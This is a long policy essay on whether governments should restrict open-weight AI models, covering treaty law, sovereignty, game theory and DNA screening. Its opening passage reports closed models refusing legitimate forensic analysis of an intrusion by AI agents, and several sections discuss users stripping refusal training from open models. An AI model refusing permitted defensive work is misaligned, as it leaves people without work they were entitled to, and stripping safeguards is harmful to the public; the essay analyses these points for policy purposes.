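Restricting open weights might do more harm than good, even if a government could do it effectively. An often-cited example is the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, which left the company with more than 17,000 recorded actions by the intruding AI agents to analyse. Hugging Face first turned to Claude Opus and Fable, but they refused much of the work. *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (Brookings, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that their guardrails "treated reverse-engineering an exploit the same as launching one".

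Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own hardware. Analysis agents built on the model reconstructed the timeline, identified which passwords and keys the intruders had touched, and separated real damage from decoys. The company said this took hours instead of the usual days. None of its sensitive data had to leave its machines, which might have mattered even if the closed models had done the analysis.

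This is good evidence that refusals hinder defenders. Closed developers can reduce this problem by giving vetted security teams less restricted access, as Anthropic did with Mythos. But vetting takes time, and a company that has just discovered an intruder cannot wait for approval. Vetting in advance would help large firms more than the small ones that seldom expect to be attacked.

The episode is a weaker argument for publishing every future model, because GLM-5.2 was good enough for the job and was already public. Explaining what an intruder did may also require less ability than breaking in, so a limit on new releases could still leave defenders with adequate tools. Nobody has shown that those tools will remain adequate as attacks become more sophisticated.

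### The industry letter and the concentration of power

On 24 July 2026, more than 230 companies and organisations signed a letter against broad restrictions, published as Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The signatories include Nvidia, Meta, Google and OpenAI, but not Anthropic. They concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" but oppose a ban. They argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that many outside researchers can find flaws a single company would miss.

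The letter compares open-weight models to open-source software, where public scrutiny has often made programs more secure. The comparison only partly fits, because a program's users have reasons to install a fix, while an attacker has no reason to replace a dangerous model. The letter also argues for protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". That rule is sensible for a product that a company can recall, but open weights cannot be recalled, so it may be too late to prevent a harm by the time it is demonstrated.

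MacCarthy, writing in Tech Policy Press, accepts the letter's main point and calls a ban on open models a terrible idea, but he denies that this exempts them from the duty to reduce risks. The signatories discuss bans at length but say little about a narrower rule, such as withholding only models that fail a test run with their refusals removed. Many signatories earn money from open models, by selling the chips that run them or hosting them for customers, but that does not make their arguments wrong.

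The strongest argument for open release is probably that allowing only closed models would give a few companies control of a technology that everyone else depends on, and outsiders would find it hard to detect those companies' failures. Brookings adds that a small group of dominant companies could shape regulation to keep out competitors. A capability ceiling on open releases would concentrate power less than a general ban, because many capable models would remain available, but it would still reserve the most powerful models for the companies that made them and the governments they answer to. People who worry more about those governments than about terrorists could reasonably reject even a narrow ceiling.

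Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works at OpenAI, thinks that open weights lead to concentration in a different way. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) describes his view that open weights discourage companies from investing in frontier models, and that a world dominated by open weights ends with the state providing AI as public infrastructure. The article replies that he misunderstands how markets create value. His employer signed the letter. Someone who fears dangerous new abilities might also see slower investment in frontier models as an advantage of open weights.

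### Poorer countries and displaced risk

Most governments could not train a frontier model. Gomes cites a finding that only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and that 30 of those have the processors used for AI. A country without these processors can still download a smaller model and adapt it to its own language and laws, without sending its citizens' data abroad. Singapore, though wealthy, has done something similar, and its national AI programme built a recent model on Alibaba's Qwen. Another article in Just Security argues that if the United States shut down its open-weight development, much of the world would build on Chinese models.

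The June directive shows why sovereignty is a concern. A ministry that relied on Fable would have lost access overnight because of a letter from an American department to an American company. It could have kept using a model whose weights it had downloaded.

The usual answer is that sovereignty requires good models but not the most dangerous ones. A ministry that wants to translate documents or answer questions about pensions does not need a model that can build exploits, and few poor countries could afford to run one the size of Kimi K3 anyway. This answer is fairly convincing for biology, because a developer can leave out much of the dangerous material without damaging the model's other abilities. It is less convincing for cyber, because a country that wants to write its own software and defend its own networks needs many of the same skills that a ceiling would restrict, and it would have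 to ask foreigners for them.

Gomes mainly argues that restrictions can move risk instead of reducing it. If governments cut off access without offering a supervised alternative, he expects people to turn to unofficial copies, offshore providers and smuggled hardware, where oversight is weakest. He cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million of restricted Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025, and a survey in which 69% of organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited AI tools.

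This evidence shows that people evade restrictions, but it does not show that restrictions fail. Smuggled chips cost more and arrive later, and a delay has some value. The employees in the survey were mostly trying to do their jobs, so their behaviour is weak evidence of what people planning attacks would do, since attackers would avoid supervised services under any policy. Displacement is more worrying for a general ban, which would drive millions of ordinary users towards unsupervised copies, than for a ceiling that affected only a handful of models.

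As an alternative, Gomes proposes controlling the hardware. Chips could produce a verifiable record of the work they do, and limit the computing available to anyone who runs a model without such a record. Weights could then circulate widely while the computers that run them stayed under some supervision. The main weakness of refusals is that users can remove them from a model, but doing so would not remove the controls from the chip. However, replacing the chips already in use would take years, and a small model on a laptop would probably escape the controls. One government also could not manage the scheme alone. If only American chips kept such records, anyone who objected could buy from Huawei, whose processors are weaker but improving. Gomes therefore thinks the scheme would probably need an international body comparable to the International Atomic Energy Agency.

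## What weapons treaties already require of states

Step 7 of the argument calls for new treaty obligations, which would be unnecessary if existing law already made governments responsible for the model weights their companies publish. The closest rules are in the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 and a Security Council resolution of 2004. Their drafters had pathogens, poisons and smuggled equipment in mind, so applying them to model weights requires some interpretation.

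A hypothetical case helps test each rule. A company in Country A publishes a capable general-purpose model that refuses dangerous requests. Someone in Country B removes the refusals and posts the altered copy, and a group in Country C uses it to plan an attack. Has Country A broken a duty it owes to other states?

Under the general law of state responsibility, Country A would be responsible for a private company's publication of the model if the company acted on the government's instructions or under its control, but not merely because the company is based there. Without such instructions or control, Country A can be at fault only for its own acts or omissions, such as failing to pass a law or ignoring a warning.

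### The Biological Weapons Convention

Each state that joins the Biological Weapons Convention promises in Article I never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire biological agents or toxins of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification, or equipment designed to use them for hostile purposes. A published model is not an agent or a toxin, and its developer did not design it to spread one. A government that used a model to develop a biological weapon would breach Article I by developing the weapon, regardless of the tools it used.

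Article III of the Biological Weapons Convention bans both transfers and assistance, but the two bans cover different recipients. A state may not transfer the forbidden items to "any recipient whatsoever", which includes terrorists, but a model is not one of those items. The ban on assistance covers a much broader range of help, since a state may not "in any way" assist in making or acquiring the weapons. However, it applies only to help given to states, groups of states and international organisations. UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention*, a summary by the UN's disarmament office, describes the article as covering help to "anyone", which is wider than the treaty's wording.

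The wider reading has some support, because the member states have repeatedly agreed at their review conferences, held about every five years, that Article III covers any recipient, including subnational ones. Lawyers take such agreements into account when they interpret a treaty. But "recipient" is the word used in the ban on transfers, so a government could still argue that the ban on assistance does not cover terrorist groups. Some national laws are clearer. An American criminal statute, for example, punishes anyone who knowingly helps a foreign state "or any organization" to acquire biological weapons.

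Country A has therefore probably not breached Article III. It gave the group no pathogen or weapon, and the company, not the government, supplied whatever help the model provided.

Article IV is more promising because it covers what private people do. Each state must take "any necessary measures" to "prohibit and prevent" the development, production and acquisition of the forbidden items on its territory or anywhere under its jurisdiction or control. In the invented case, Country C has the clearest duty to stop the group because the group is working there. If the group were in Country A, Country A would have the same duty, and the dispute would be about which measures are "necessary".

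The measures the convention requires could reasonably include limits on publishing weights. "Prevent" presumably adds something to "prohibit", and a government that only prosecutes people after an attack has not prevented that attack. If a model with its refusal training removed supplied exactly what a group lacked, keeping that model unpublished might have been a necessary measure. But the same reasoning would also apply to textbooks, university courses and ordinary laboratory equipment. The convention also lets each state act "in accordance with its constitutional processes", which gives governments considerable choice about how to meet the duty.

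Whether Article IV of the Biological Weapons Convention requires a state to restrict the publication of model weights probably depends on how much models help people build weapons. The laboratory trial of 2025 found only a modest and uncertain benefit for novices, so a government can fairly say that restricting weights is unnecessary and that screening DNA orders would do more. Its case would be weaker if its own institute had tested a model without refusals and found that it could guide a novice to a working weapon, and the government had still let the company publish it. Article IV could therefore come to require limits on publication as models improve, even without an amendment. No court or government is yet known to have read it that way.

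### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The chemical convention does not have the same gap. Under Article I(1)(d), a state may not "assist, encourage or induce, in any way, anyone" to do what the convention forbids (*CWC Treaty*, US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site). India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention, in *Information About the Convention*, reads this as covering help to individuals and groups as well as to other states.

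Article I binds only governments, but Article VII requires each state to forbid people and companies on its territory to do anything that the convention forbids a state to do. The state must back this up with criminal penalties that also apply to its own citizens abroad. Pakistan's implementing law, available from Derechos, provides that "no person" may assist anyone else in a prohibited activity, so a company can itself commit the offence.

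If Country A has such a law and enforces it, it has probably done what Article VII requires, even though the company published the model. Whether the company broke the law depends on what the company knew. The convention does not specify what a person must know or intend to "assist". Without a requirement of knowledge or intent, a shop that unwittingly sold glassware to a poisoner would be guilty. National laws usually include one, and the American statute applies only to people who act "knowingly".

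The company in the invented case knows that some of its millions of users will be malicious, as does any maker of knives or telephones. That knowledge alone is unlikely to be enough to convict it. Its legal position would be worse if its own worst-case test had shown that the model could help someone make a chemical weapon, though it would still know of no particular attacker. A prosecutor would have a fairly strong case if the police had told the company that a named group was waiting for the release and the company published the model anyway. The person in Country B may be easier to convict than the company, especially if they advertised the stripped copy to people who wanted to make weapons.

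### Resolution 1540

*United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540* (2004) was written to address terrorists and smugglers, to whom the two conventions apply only through national law. The Council adopted it under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, so it binds every UN member, including countries that never joined the conventions. Chatham House's *Terrorism and Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004) notes that adopting the resolution was faster than negotiating a treaty, but its effect would depend largely on whether governments carried it out.

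UN Security Council Resolution 1540 imposes three main duties. States must not support non-state actors who attempt to acquire nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. They must pass and enforce laws against such attempts, covering accomplices and people who assist or finance them. They must also control "related materials", including their export.

The definition of "related materials" covers technology as well as physical items such as chemicals and centrifuges. The technology must be usable for designing, developing, producing or using one of these weapons or its means of delivery. It must also fall under a relevant multilateral treaty or arrangement, or appear on a national control list. A sufficiently capable open-weight model might well meet the first condition, but neither convention mentions model weights, and neither the American nor the Chinese export rules discussed earlier would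 control published weights.

This duty is somewhat circular, because each government largely decides what goes on its own list and then has to control what is on it. That could also be useful. If several governments listed the weights of models that could help someone build a biological weapon, they could bring those weights under a binding resolution without negotiating a new treaty. It is unclear how far one country's list would bind another. If every country had to control whatever any other country listed, the United States or China could write export law for the rest of the world, which few governments would accept.

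Country A has not supported the group in any ordinary sense. It would be in breach if it had no law against helping terrorists acquire weapons, or if it had put such weights on its control list and then let companies export them freely.

### How publishing can take technology out of control

The "arrangements" in the definition include two informal groups of exporting countries. The Australia Group, which has 43 participants, coordinates controls on goods useful for chemical and biological weapons. The Wassenaar Arrangement does the same for conventional arms and many goods with both civilian and military uses. Members of each group agree on common lists of controlled goods and apply them through their own laws. Neither group is a treaty body, and China is not a member of either.

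Both groups control some technology, meaning the specific information needed to develop, produce or use an item on their lists. Both exclude technology "in the public domain", which people can pass on without restriction. Copyright alone does not take technology out of the public domain. The exclusion protects scientists, who could hardly work if every journal article needed an export licence. It also exists partly because licensing cannot make widely known information secret again.

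The public-domain exclusion creates the same odd incentive to publish model weights as the American exemption for published weights. If a model contains unpublished know-how about producing a toxin on the Australia Group's list, a company may need a licence to send the weights to one foreign customer. But if the company posts them on a public website, the know-how enters the public domain, and nobody afterwards needs a licence to pass it on.

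Governments might still require a licence for the original upload, because the information is not yet public. The Dutch government took this position in 2012, when it required the virologist Ron Fouchier to get an export licence before he published research on bird flu. He obtained one under protest and went to court. A lower court sided with the government in 2013, but an appeals court set that ruling aside two years later without settling whether publishing the research counted as an export that needed a licence.

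Another difficulty is that most of a model's weights do not contain specific information about controlled items. The sensitive information may appear only when the model answers a question. In *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity*, Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel (2025) point out that a model trained entirely on public data can combine it into something no single source contains, which may count as new, controlled information. They add that if a public model passed such information to foreigners, its developer or deployer could be responsible for an export. Treating the answer as an export works for a chatbot on a company's own servers, but when someone runs a downloaded model in Country C, the model generates the information there and nothing crosses a border.

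### The duty of due diligence

States also have duties, including due diligence, under customary law, which comes from what governments consistently do and accept as binding. In the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, after British warships struck mines in Albanian waters, the International Court of Justice held that a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used to violate other states' rights. The Court found that Albania must have known about the mines and should have warned the ships, though it did not find that Albania had laid them.

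A state can meet a duty of due diligence by making a reasonable effort, even if that effort fails. The International Court of Justice held in a 2007 genocide case that a state's duty to prevent genocide begins when it learns, or should normally have learned, of a serious risk, and that how much it must do depends on its power to influence events. If similar reasoning applied to AI models, a government could not escape the duty simply by declining to test them.

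Open weights make this duty hard to apply because a government rarely learns of a specific danger while it can still prevent it. Before publication, Country A can stop the company but usually knows only that somebody might misuse the model. It may learn about the group months later, when it can no longer recall the copies. It could still warn Country C, and *Corfu Channel* suggests that it should. A strong claim against Country A would need good evidence of a specific danger before the upload, and that evidence would most likely come from tests that no treaty requires.

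The results for the invented case are as follows.

| Rule | Has Country A breached it? | What could change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Biological convention, Article III | Probably not | The government itself supplies weights to a state that it knows wants the weapons |
| Biological convention, Article IV | Probably not | The group works in Country A, and official tests had shown the danger |
| Chemical convention, Articles I and VII | Not if it bans assistance and enforces the ban | It refuses to prosecute a company that knew of the plot |
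| Resolution 1540 | Not if it has the required laws | It lists such weights and then fails to control them |
| Due diligence | Probably not | It receives a specific warning while it can still stop the release |

### Who checks compliance

The chemical convention has an inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. States declare their relevant chemicals and factories, and inspectors visit to check the declarations. A state that suspects another of cheating can request a short-notice challenge inspection, though none ever has. By July 2023 the OPCW had confirmed the destruction of every chemical weapons stockpile its members had declared.

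The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. A state that suspects a breach can complain to the Security Council, where the permanent members have a veto. Russia complained in 2022 about laboratories in Ukraine, and only China joined it in voting for an inquiry.

The UN Secretary-General can send experts to investigate an alleged use of chemical or biological weapons, under a mechanism created in 1987. 闫 (2026) reports in *中俄等18国发表联合声明* that Russia, China and 16 other countries called in October 2026 for a review of the mechanism's procedures, citing new threats including chemical and biological terrorism. The procedures have not changed since 1990, apart from some technical appendices revised in 2007. An investigation might trace an attack to its source, but it begins only after someone has apparently used a weapon.

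Biology is harder to inspect than chemistry because the same equipment serves peaceful and hostile purposes, and a small laboratory can grow a dangerous quantity of a pathogen from a tiny sample. Lewis (2026), in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, notes that negotiators once considered restrictions on breweries. He also cites the American bombing of a Sudanese pharmaceutical plant in 1998, which was based partly on a soil sample taken nearby. Lewis describes the plant as a suspected biological weapons site, though American officials at the time spoke of a nerve gas ingredient. In either case, the bombing shows how badly remote evidence can mislead.

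Adding inspectors like the OPCW's to the biological convention would not by itself bring AI models under control. OPCW inspectors can check a factory's stocks against its declaration, but there is no declared quantity of knowledge to check a model against. The OPCW has at least begun to study the subject, and its scientific advisers published a report, *Artificial Intelligence* (OPCW, 2026), in March.

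### Where the biological weapons talks stand

Governments have tried before to add a verification system to the Biological Weapons Convention. A 1994 conference set up a group to draft measures for a "legally binding instrument" (BWC Implementation Support Unit, 2023). The talks stopped in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would put commercial and defence secrets at risk.

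The current attempt began in 2022, when a review conference created a working group to develop measures, "including possible legally-binding measures" (BWC Working Group, *Draft final report of the Working Group*, 2025). The group's tenth and last scheduled session opened in Geneva on 7 December 2026. UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged delegates to agree on a report that week and warned that AI and other technologies were making biology's destructive power more accessible (Hürriyet Daily News, *AI boosting biological weapons threat*).

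Before that session, delegates had agreed, at least informally, on 93.5% of the draft report. That figure may overstate how close the talks are to success, because the group works by consensus and agreement on a paragraph commits nobody until everyone accepts the whole report. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a daily account of the August session, shows delegates publicly withdrawing support for wording they had accepted in private. An Italian ambassador who had presided over the 2022 conference warned that the whole process could implode if delegates failed in December.

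Most of the remaining disputes are old. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) describes one between countries that want easier access to biological materials and technology and countries that want to keep their right to refuse exports. This dispute would probably also affect any rule on model weights, because a poorer country could see them as another technology that richer countries were withholding.

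In its November 2025 policy paper on arms control, quoted in CBW Events' *The Seventh Session of the BWC Working Group* (2025), China advocates a legally binding protocol with an effective verification mechanism. China risks little by taking this position while other countries are blocking one, so the position does not show how intrusive an inspection China would accept.

The United States' aims are less clear. In September 2025 President Trump told the UN that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the convention with an AI verification system. Neither the White House nor the State Department published a plan, as The Trench's *A very thin gruel indeed* points out. Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, advised other countries to worry less about the details and use the political opening. But software cannot replace inspection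 rights that states have not agreed to, as Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* acknowledges. Such a system might help members compare the information they already share.

In August 2026 the American delegation questioned the words "legally-binding" in the passage on verification. It also proposed deleting a reference to the Tianjin guidelines, a voluntary code of conduct for biologists that Chinese and American scientists helped to write. China had wanted the report to endorse the code and would accept nothing weaker than "acknowledge". A binding protocol seems a long way off if the two governments cannot agree on how the report should mention a voluntary code. Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026) reports that the administration also opposes setting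 AI rules through international governing bodies.

Unofficial contacts have gone better. In February 2026 the American nonprofit NTI and the Chinese arms control association CACDA published the *Joint Statement on Shared Priorities for Strengthened Biosecurity and Responsible AI-Biotechnology Innovation*, which calls for cooperation to keep non-state actors from misusing biology. The open-weights argument is about the same kind of attacker, but the statement does not bind either government.

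Even a successful session in December would produce only recommendations for a review conference in 2027. These would include creating a body to assess new science and technology, where members could raise open-weight models, and holding further talks on verification. The chair warned in August that some decisions might otherwise have to wait for the following conference, in 2032.

### Why cyber attack has no equivalent treaty

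If the group in Country C used the stripped model to break into banks, none of the three instruments would apply. No treaty bans developing tools for cyber attacks or requires governments to keep them from non-state actors, even though the evidence that open-weight models help attackers is strongest for cyber attacks.

Governments have renounced chemical and biological weapons, at least on paper, but many use hacking for espionage and war and do not want to give it up. A ban on hacking tools would also be hard to define, since defenders use much of the same software as attackers, and harder to verify, because a state can store its tools on any computer. Russia has long called for a treaty, while Western countries have generally preferred to apply existing international law and add voluntary norms.

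UN members endorsed 11 non-binding cyber norms in 2015. One is that states should seek to prevent the spread of malicious tools and techniques, which describes the problem fairly well. The Wassenaar Arrangement lists some software for controlling intrusions into other people's computers, but it covers only specially designed products, not general-purpose models. It also excludes software in the public domain.

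Treaties on cybercrime are binding and come somewhat closer. Countries that join the Budapest Convention of 2001 must generally make it a crime to distribute a program designed or adapted primarily for hacking offences, if the distributor intends it to be used for such offences. The United States is a member, but China is not. A newer UN convention has a similar provision but needs 40 ratifications to take effect. China signed it when it opened for signature in October 2025, and the United States did not.

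Under either convention, the company in Country A would probably not be guilty of an offense, because it built its model for general use. Someone who adapted a copy to break into networks and sold it to criminals could be guilty. But these treaties require governments to punish offenders, and a government that does so has met its obligation even if the model can still be downloaded everywhere.

The remaining basis for a claim is due diligence, which a state might invoke over Kimi K3. Beijing could have stopped the upload in the 11 days between Moonshot's announcement and its release of the weights. If Chinese officials knew during that time that the model could attack small company networks on its own, a country whose businesses later suffered such attacks could argue that China knew of the risk and could have prevented the attacks. France and the Netherlands hold that due diligence is binding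 in cyberspace. Britain, whose institute helped to test Kimi K3, stated in 2021 that states' practice had not yet established such a rule.

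## Whether open weights strengthen the case for binding obligations

No existing treaty clearly obliges a government to stop its companies from publishing dangerous weights. Step 7 of the argument is that governments should therefore take on such a duty. Attackers in any country can download weights published in Hangzhou or California, and they will presumably choose the most capable model available. The risk to every country therefore depends on the most permissive country with a leading developer. That country also keeps much of the benefit of its companies' releases while the harm falls on everybody, which gives it a reason to break any promise to restrict them.

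Experts from China and the West accept part of this argument. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) drew up the *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including employees of Alibaba, ByteDance, OpenAI and Anthropic. It states that the risks spread "internationally and irreversibly" once weights are public, and that managing misuse is a shared international interest. But it sets priorities for research, not policy, and governments can pursue a shared interest without a treaty.

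### Two countries and a prisoner's dilemma

Suppose countries A and B each have a company with a new model that would be dangerous without its refusals, and the two models are equally capable. Each government can let its company publish the weights or make it withhold them. In this example, which uses invented numbers, publishing brings 6 points of benefit from customers, influence and free improvements by outsiders, split equally if both companies publish. The attacks expected after a release do 5 points of harm to every country. A second release adds no further harm, because attackers already have an equally capable model.

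| | B holds back | B publishes |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | A 0, B 0 | A −5, B +1 |
| **A publishes** | A +1, B −5 | A −2, B −2 |

If B holds back, A gets 1 point by publishing (6 − 5) and nothing by holding back. If B publishes, A loses 2 points by publishing (3 − 5) and 5 by holding back. A does better by publishing in both cases, and so does B. The result is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both publish and lose 2 points each, although they would lose nothing if both held back.

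A promise doesn't change the numbers in the table, and a treaty changes them only if breaking it carries a penalty. If A lost more than 1 point by breaking the treaty, perhaps through reduced trade or lost access to chips, A would hold back for as long as B did.

With these benefits, the two countries need a treaty with penalties only if a release does each of them between 3 and 6 points of harm. If the harm were only 2 points, both would gain 1 point by publishing together, and neither would want a treaty. If it were 8 points, A would lose 2 by publishing alone, so it would hold back as long as it trusted B to do the same. A joint declaration and some shared test results might then be enough.

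Both governments have behaved as if the harm were at the low end. Beijing let Moonshot publish Kimi K3, and Washington has no rule against publishing weights. Even if they are right about today's models, they may be wrong about next year's. They may also disagree about how large the harm is. If A thinks it is 2 points and B thinks it is 5, A will see B's draft treaty as an attempt to hold back A's companies. They probably need some agreement on how to measure the danger before they can agree on a treaty.

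The example also makes promises look weaker than they may be, because it has only one round. Developers publish a major model every month or two, so the two governments face the same choice repeatedly. If A broke its promise, it would gain 1 point once and then lose 2 points in every later round in which B retaliated by publishing too, so a patient government would keep its word. Cooperation is fragile, though, if a government cares mostly about the next year or believes that one more release will give it a lasting lead.

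### A third country that does not sign

Now suppose A and B sign a treaty with effective penalties and country C stays out. If C's model is as good as A's and B's, C publishes it and collects all 6 points. If C's model is weaker, suppose it brings C 2 points and takes 1 point from every country.

| What the countries do | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three hold back | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A and B hold back, C publishes an equally capable model | −5 | −5 | +1 |
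| All three publish equally capable models | −3 | −3 | −3 |
| A and B hold back, C publishes a weaker model | −1 | −1 | +1 |

If the outsider is as capable as A and B, then A and B suffer the full harm and give up their share of the benefit, so each would do better by leaving the treaty. If it is weaker, the treaty is still worth having, because A and B lose only 1 point each instead of the 2 they would lose without it.

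In late 2026, AI developers outside the United States and China are weaker, so the American and Chinese governments could achieve a good deal on their own. A treaty between two countries is also much easier to negotiate than one among 190. It would become less effective as companies in France, the Gulf or elsewhere caught up, or if a Chinese developer moved abroad to avoid the rules.

Treaties can give outsiders a reason to join. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, forbade its members to trade those chemicals with non-members. An AI treaty could similarly deny advanced chips and large cloud contracts to developers in countries that refused to sign. This would work for as long as members controlled most of the chip supply.

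### What a treaty could require

Governments could bind themselves to at least four different things, and the fact that anyone can remove refusals does not support them all equally.

| Duty | What each state would require | Support from the removability of refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Companies test a model without its refusals before they publish it, and share the results | Strong |
| Ceiling | Companies do not publish models above an agreed level of ability | Strong on how to measure ability, weak on where to set the limit |
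| Hosts | Companies that run models for customers filter requests and check accounts | Moderate |
| Physical steps | Suppliers screen orders for materials such as synthetic DNA | None needed |

Open weights most directly support a duty to test how a model performs without its refusals. If a Chinese company reports that its model refuses 99% of dangerous requests, the American government learns almost nothing about what an attacker in Ohio could do with a copy. Officials need to know what the model can do once the refusals are gone, and no law now expressly requires a company to test for this. Such a duty would be a light burden because it would not forbid any release, but for the same reason it might achieve little by itself.

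A company could not meet a binding limit on the dangerous capabilities of open-weight models by training a model to refuse, because users can remove that training. But the fact that refusals can be removed doesn't show how strict the limit should be, or that the world needs one yet. Both depend on how much released models help attackers. The evidence of such help is strongest for cyberattacks, where a limit would be hardest to write. A limit on knowledge relevant to biological weapons would inconvenience far fewer people, but the evidence that one is needed is weaker.

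Rules on hosts would restore some system-level safeguards for models too large for most people to run themselves. States could regulate hosts on their own territory and agree on minimum standards by treaty, but customers could still use a host in a country outside the treaty.

### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Controls on physical steps do not depend on controlling models. One example is the screening of DNA orders, which would be worth doing even if language models did not exist. Many laboratories buy DNA from companies that make it to order. Before filling an order, a careful supplier compares the requested sequence with a list of sequences from dangerous organisms and checks that the customer has a legitimate reason to want it.

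Still, screening is more valuable when refusals can be removed from a model. Suppose an attacker needs both good advice and the right material, and has a 10% chance of getting the first and a 20% chance of getting the second. The chance of getting both is 2%, and better screening that halved the 20% would reduce it to 1%. If a model without refusals raises the chance of good advice to 40%, the chance of getting both rises to 8%. The same improvement in screening then reduces it to 4%, preventing four percentage points of risk instead of one. Someone who accepts the argument so far could therefore reasonably conclude that governments should negotiate about DNA screening and not about models.

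Screening in the United States has been voluntary. In February 2026, Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced a bill that would require suppliers to screen orders and verify their customers' identities, according to *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (Teran, 2026). Teran calls it the first serious bipartisan legislation to mandate screening, but could not say that spring whether it would advance through Congress.

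One weakness is that the bill relies on comparing orders with known dangerous sequences. Analysts told Teran that this may be insufficient now that AI tools can design sequences unlike any on a list. Some proposals would have suppliers take on the harder task of predicting what a sequence does, instead of only checking what it resembles. A novice following a chatbot's advice would probably order something known, so the existing method should still catch many of the people developers worry about most.

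A national law also leaves a gap, because a customer turned away by an American supplier can try one abroad. The Singapore group therefore lists global screening among its priorities. As with model weights, the risk depends on the most permissive supplier, but the consequences are milder because customs officers can stop a physical package and every new attacker has to place a new order. A country that tightens its screening rules in 2028 will therefore make later attacks harder, whereas tightening the rules on weights that year would not affect models published in 2027.

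DNA screening only helps against biological attacks. For chemical weapons, the Chemical Weapons Convention already requires states to monitor certain ingredients. Cyber attacks have no comparable physical step, because attackers can do everything with a computer and a network connection. A government that is mainly worried about cyber attacks has to focus on models, hosts, or its own defences.

### How anyone would detect a breach

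Arms control often fails over inspections. A state can hide a small biological laboratory in an ordinary building, and the members of the Biological Weapons Convention have never agreed on how to look for one. Openly published weights are much easier to detect. A company that wants users has to tell people about its model, and any government can download the file and test it within days. Few companies can train a leading model, so even an anonymous upload would have few plausible sources.

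The 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in outer space is a useful precedent. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union could detect such tests from a distance, so they did not need inspectors on one another's territory. They left out underground tests because they could not agree on how to inspect for them. A rule on publishing model weights could similarly be checked from a distance, but a rule on what companies may train in private would require inspections.

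Easy detection also makes modest penalties effective. In the two-country example, A gains 1 point by cheating. If B is certain to notice, a penalty of just over 1 point deters A. If B had only a 20% chance of noticing, the penalty would have to exceed 5 points.

The drawback is that B notices the breach too late. One nuclear test does limited damage, and a state that gets caught can stop testing. But by the time a government has downloaded a forbidden model, thousands of other people have too, and no penalty will get the copies back. A treaty that only punished breaches would therefore deter governments that weigh the consequences in advance, but it would not prevent a mistake, a leak or a release by a company that ignored its own government.

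A notice period would help with this. Each state could agree to notify the others before one of its companies publishes a model near the ceiling, and to give their testers access in the meantime. This is practical, since UK AISI and CAISI tested the cyber skills of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, before its weights were public. However, they had no right to that access and no way to act on the results. A treaty could establish a right to access without much controversy, but letting one country's testers delay another country's release would be far harder to negotiate.

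Testers would still have to trust the company to publish the same model they had examined. Comparing the two after release would be fairly easy, and a company that had swapped them would struggle to explain the change.

### Old copies and attackers who sign nothing

A treaty could not recall open-weight models that people have already downloaded, so it would be of little use if those models were already good enough for a catastrophic attack. They are probably not good enough in biology, and in computer security defenders can gradually fix the flaws that an old model can exploit. Most of a treaty's benefit would therefore come from limiting models that nobody has published yet, and each capable model released before the treaty would reduce that benefit.

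The Biological Weapons Convention does not bind terrorists or criminals, but governments still value it because it obliges them to control what happens on their own territory. A treaty on model weights would have the same limitation, but it would target the few companies that can train a leading model. Governments could identify these companies by their offices, bank accounts and electricity use, and most of the companies would obey their own governments.

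Theft is a better reason for doubt. Even if a company obeys a ceiling, a thief could steal the weights from its servers and publish them. Teran mentions reports that people gained unauthorised access to Mythos within days of its announcement in April, although Anthropic had offered it only to vetted partners. That is less serious than copying the weights, but a treaty that kept dangerous models private would also have to require companies to guard them well, because otherwise it would delay publication only until someone stole the weights.

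### Thresholds and the speed of negotiation

A threshold that looks sensible when diplomats sign a treaty may be obsolete when the treaty takes effect. The EU's threshold, for example, counts the calculations used in training, but developers can reach a given level of ability with less computing each year. A count of calculations also leaves out the software around a model. Hanna Foerster, a Cambridge researcher whom Hall interviewed, thinks much of the danger lies in this "harness", which lets a model run code and act by itself. A ceiling would therefore have to be based on how a model performs in tests with good tools attached, and leave a margin for better tools later.

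The Chemical Weapons Convention lists specific chemicals in an annex, which members can change by a simpler procedure than the one for amending the treaty itself. In 2019 they used it to add the Novichok nerve agents, a year after the Novichok attack in Salisbury, England. An AI treaty could likewise state a general duty in its main text and leave the tests and scores to a technical committee. That committee would need to work faster than the convention's members, who first added chemicals to the annex 22 years after the convention took effect.

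It would also need a threshold to put in the annex. Experts told Teran that the field has produced many test scores without first deciding how much risk is tolerable, so officials cannot base decisions on the scores. This seems a more serious problem than thresholds going out of date, because diplomats can update an existing threshold, but no government has yet proposed one for how much a released model may help a novice.

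The time needed to negotiate a treaty is a separate difficulty. The Singapore group puts open-weight models 3 to 12 months behind the frontier, depending on the ability. If that lag held and a treaty took five years to negotiate, everything closed models could do when the talks began would be freely available at least four years before the talks ended. States have been trying to add verification to the Biological Weapons Convention for more than 30 years.

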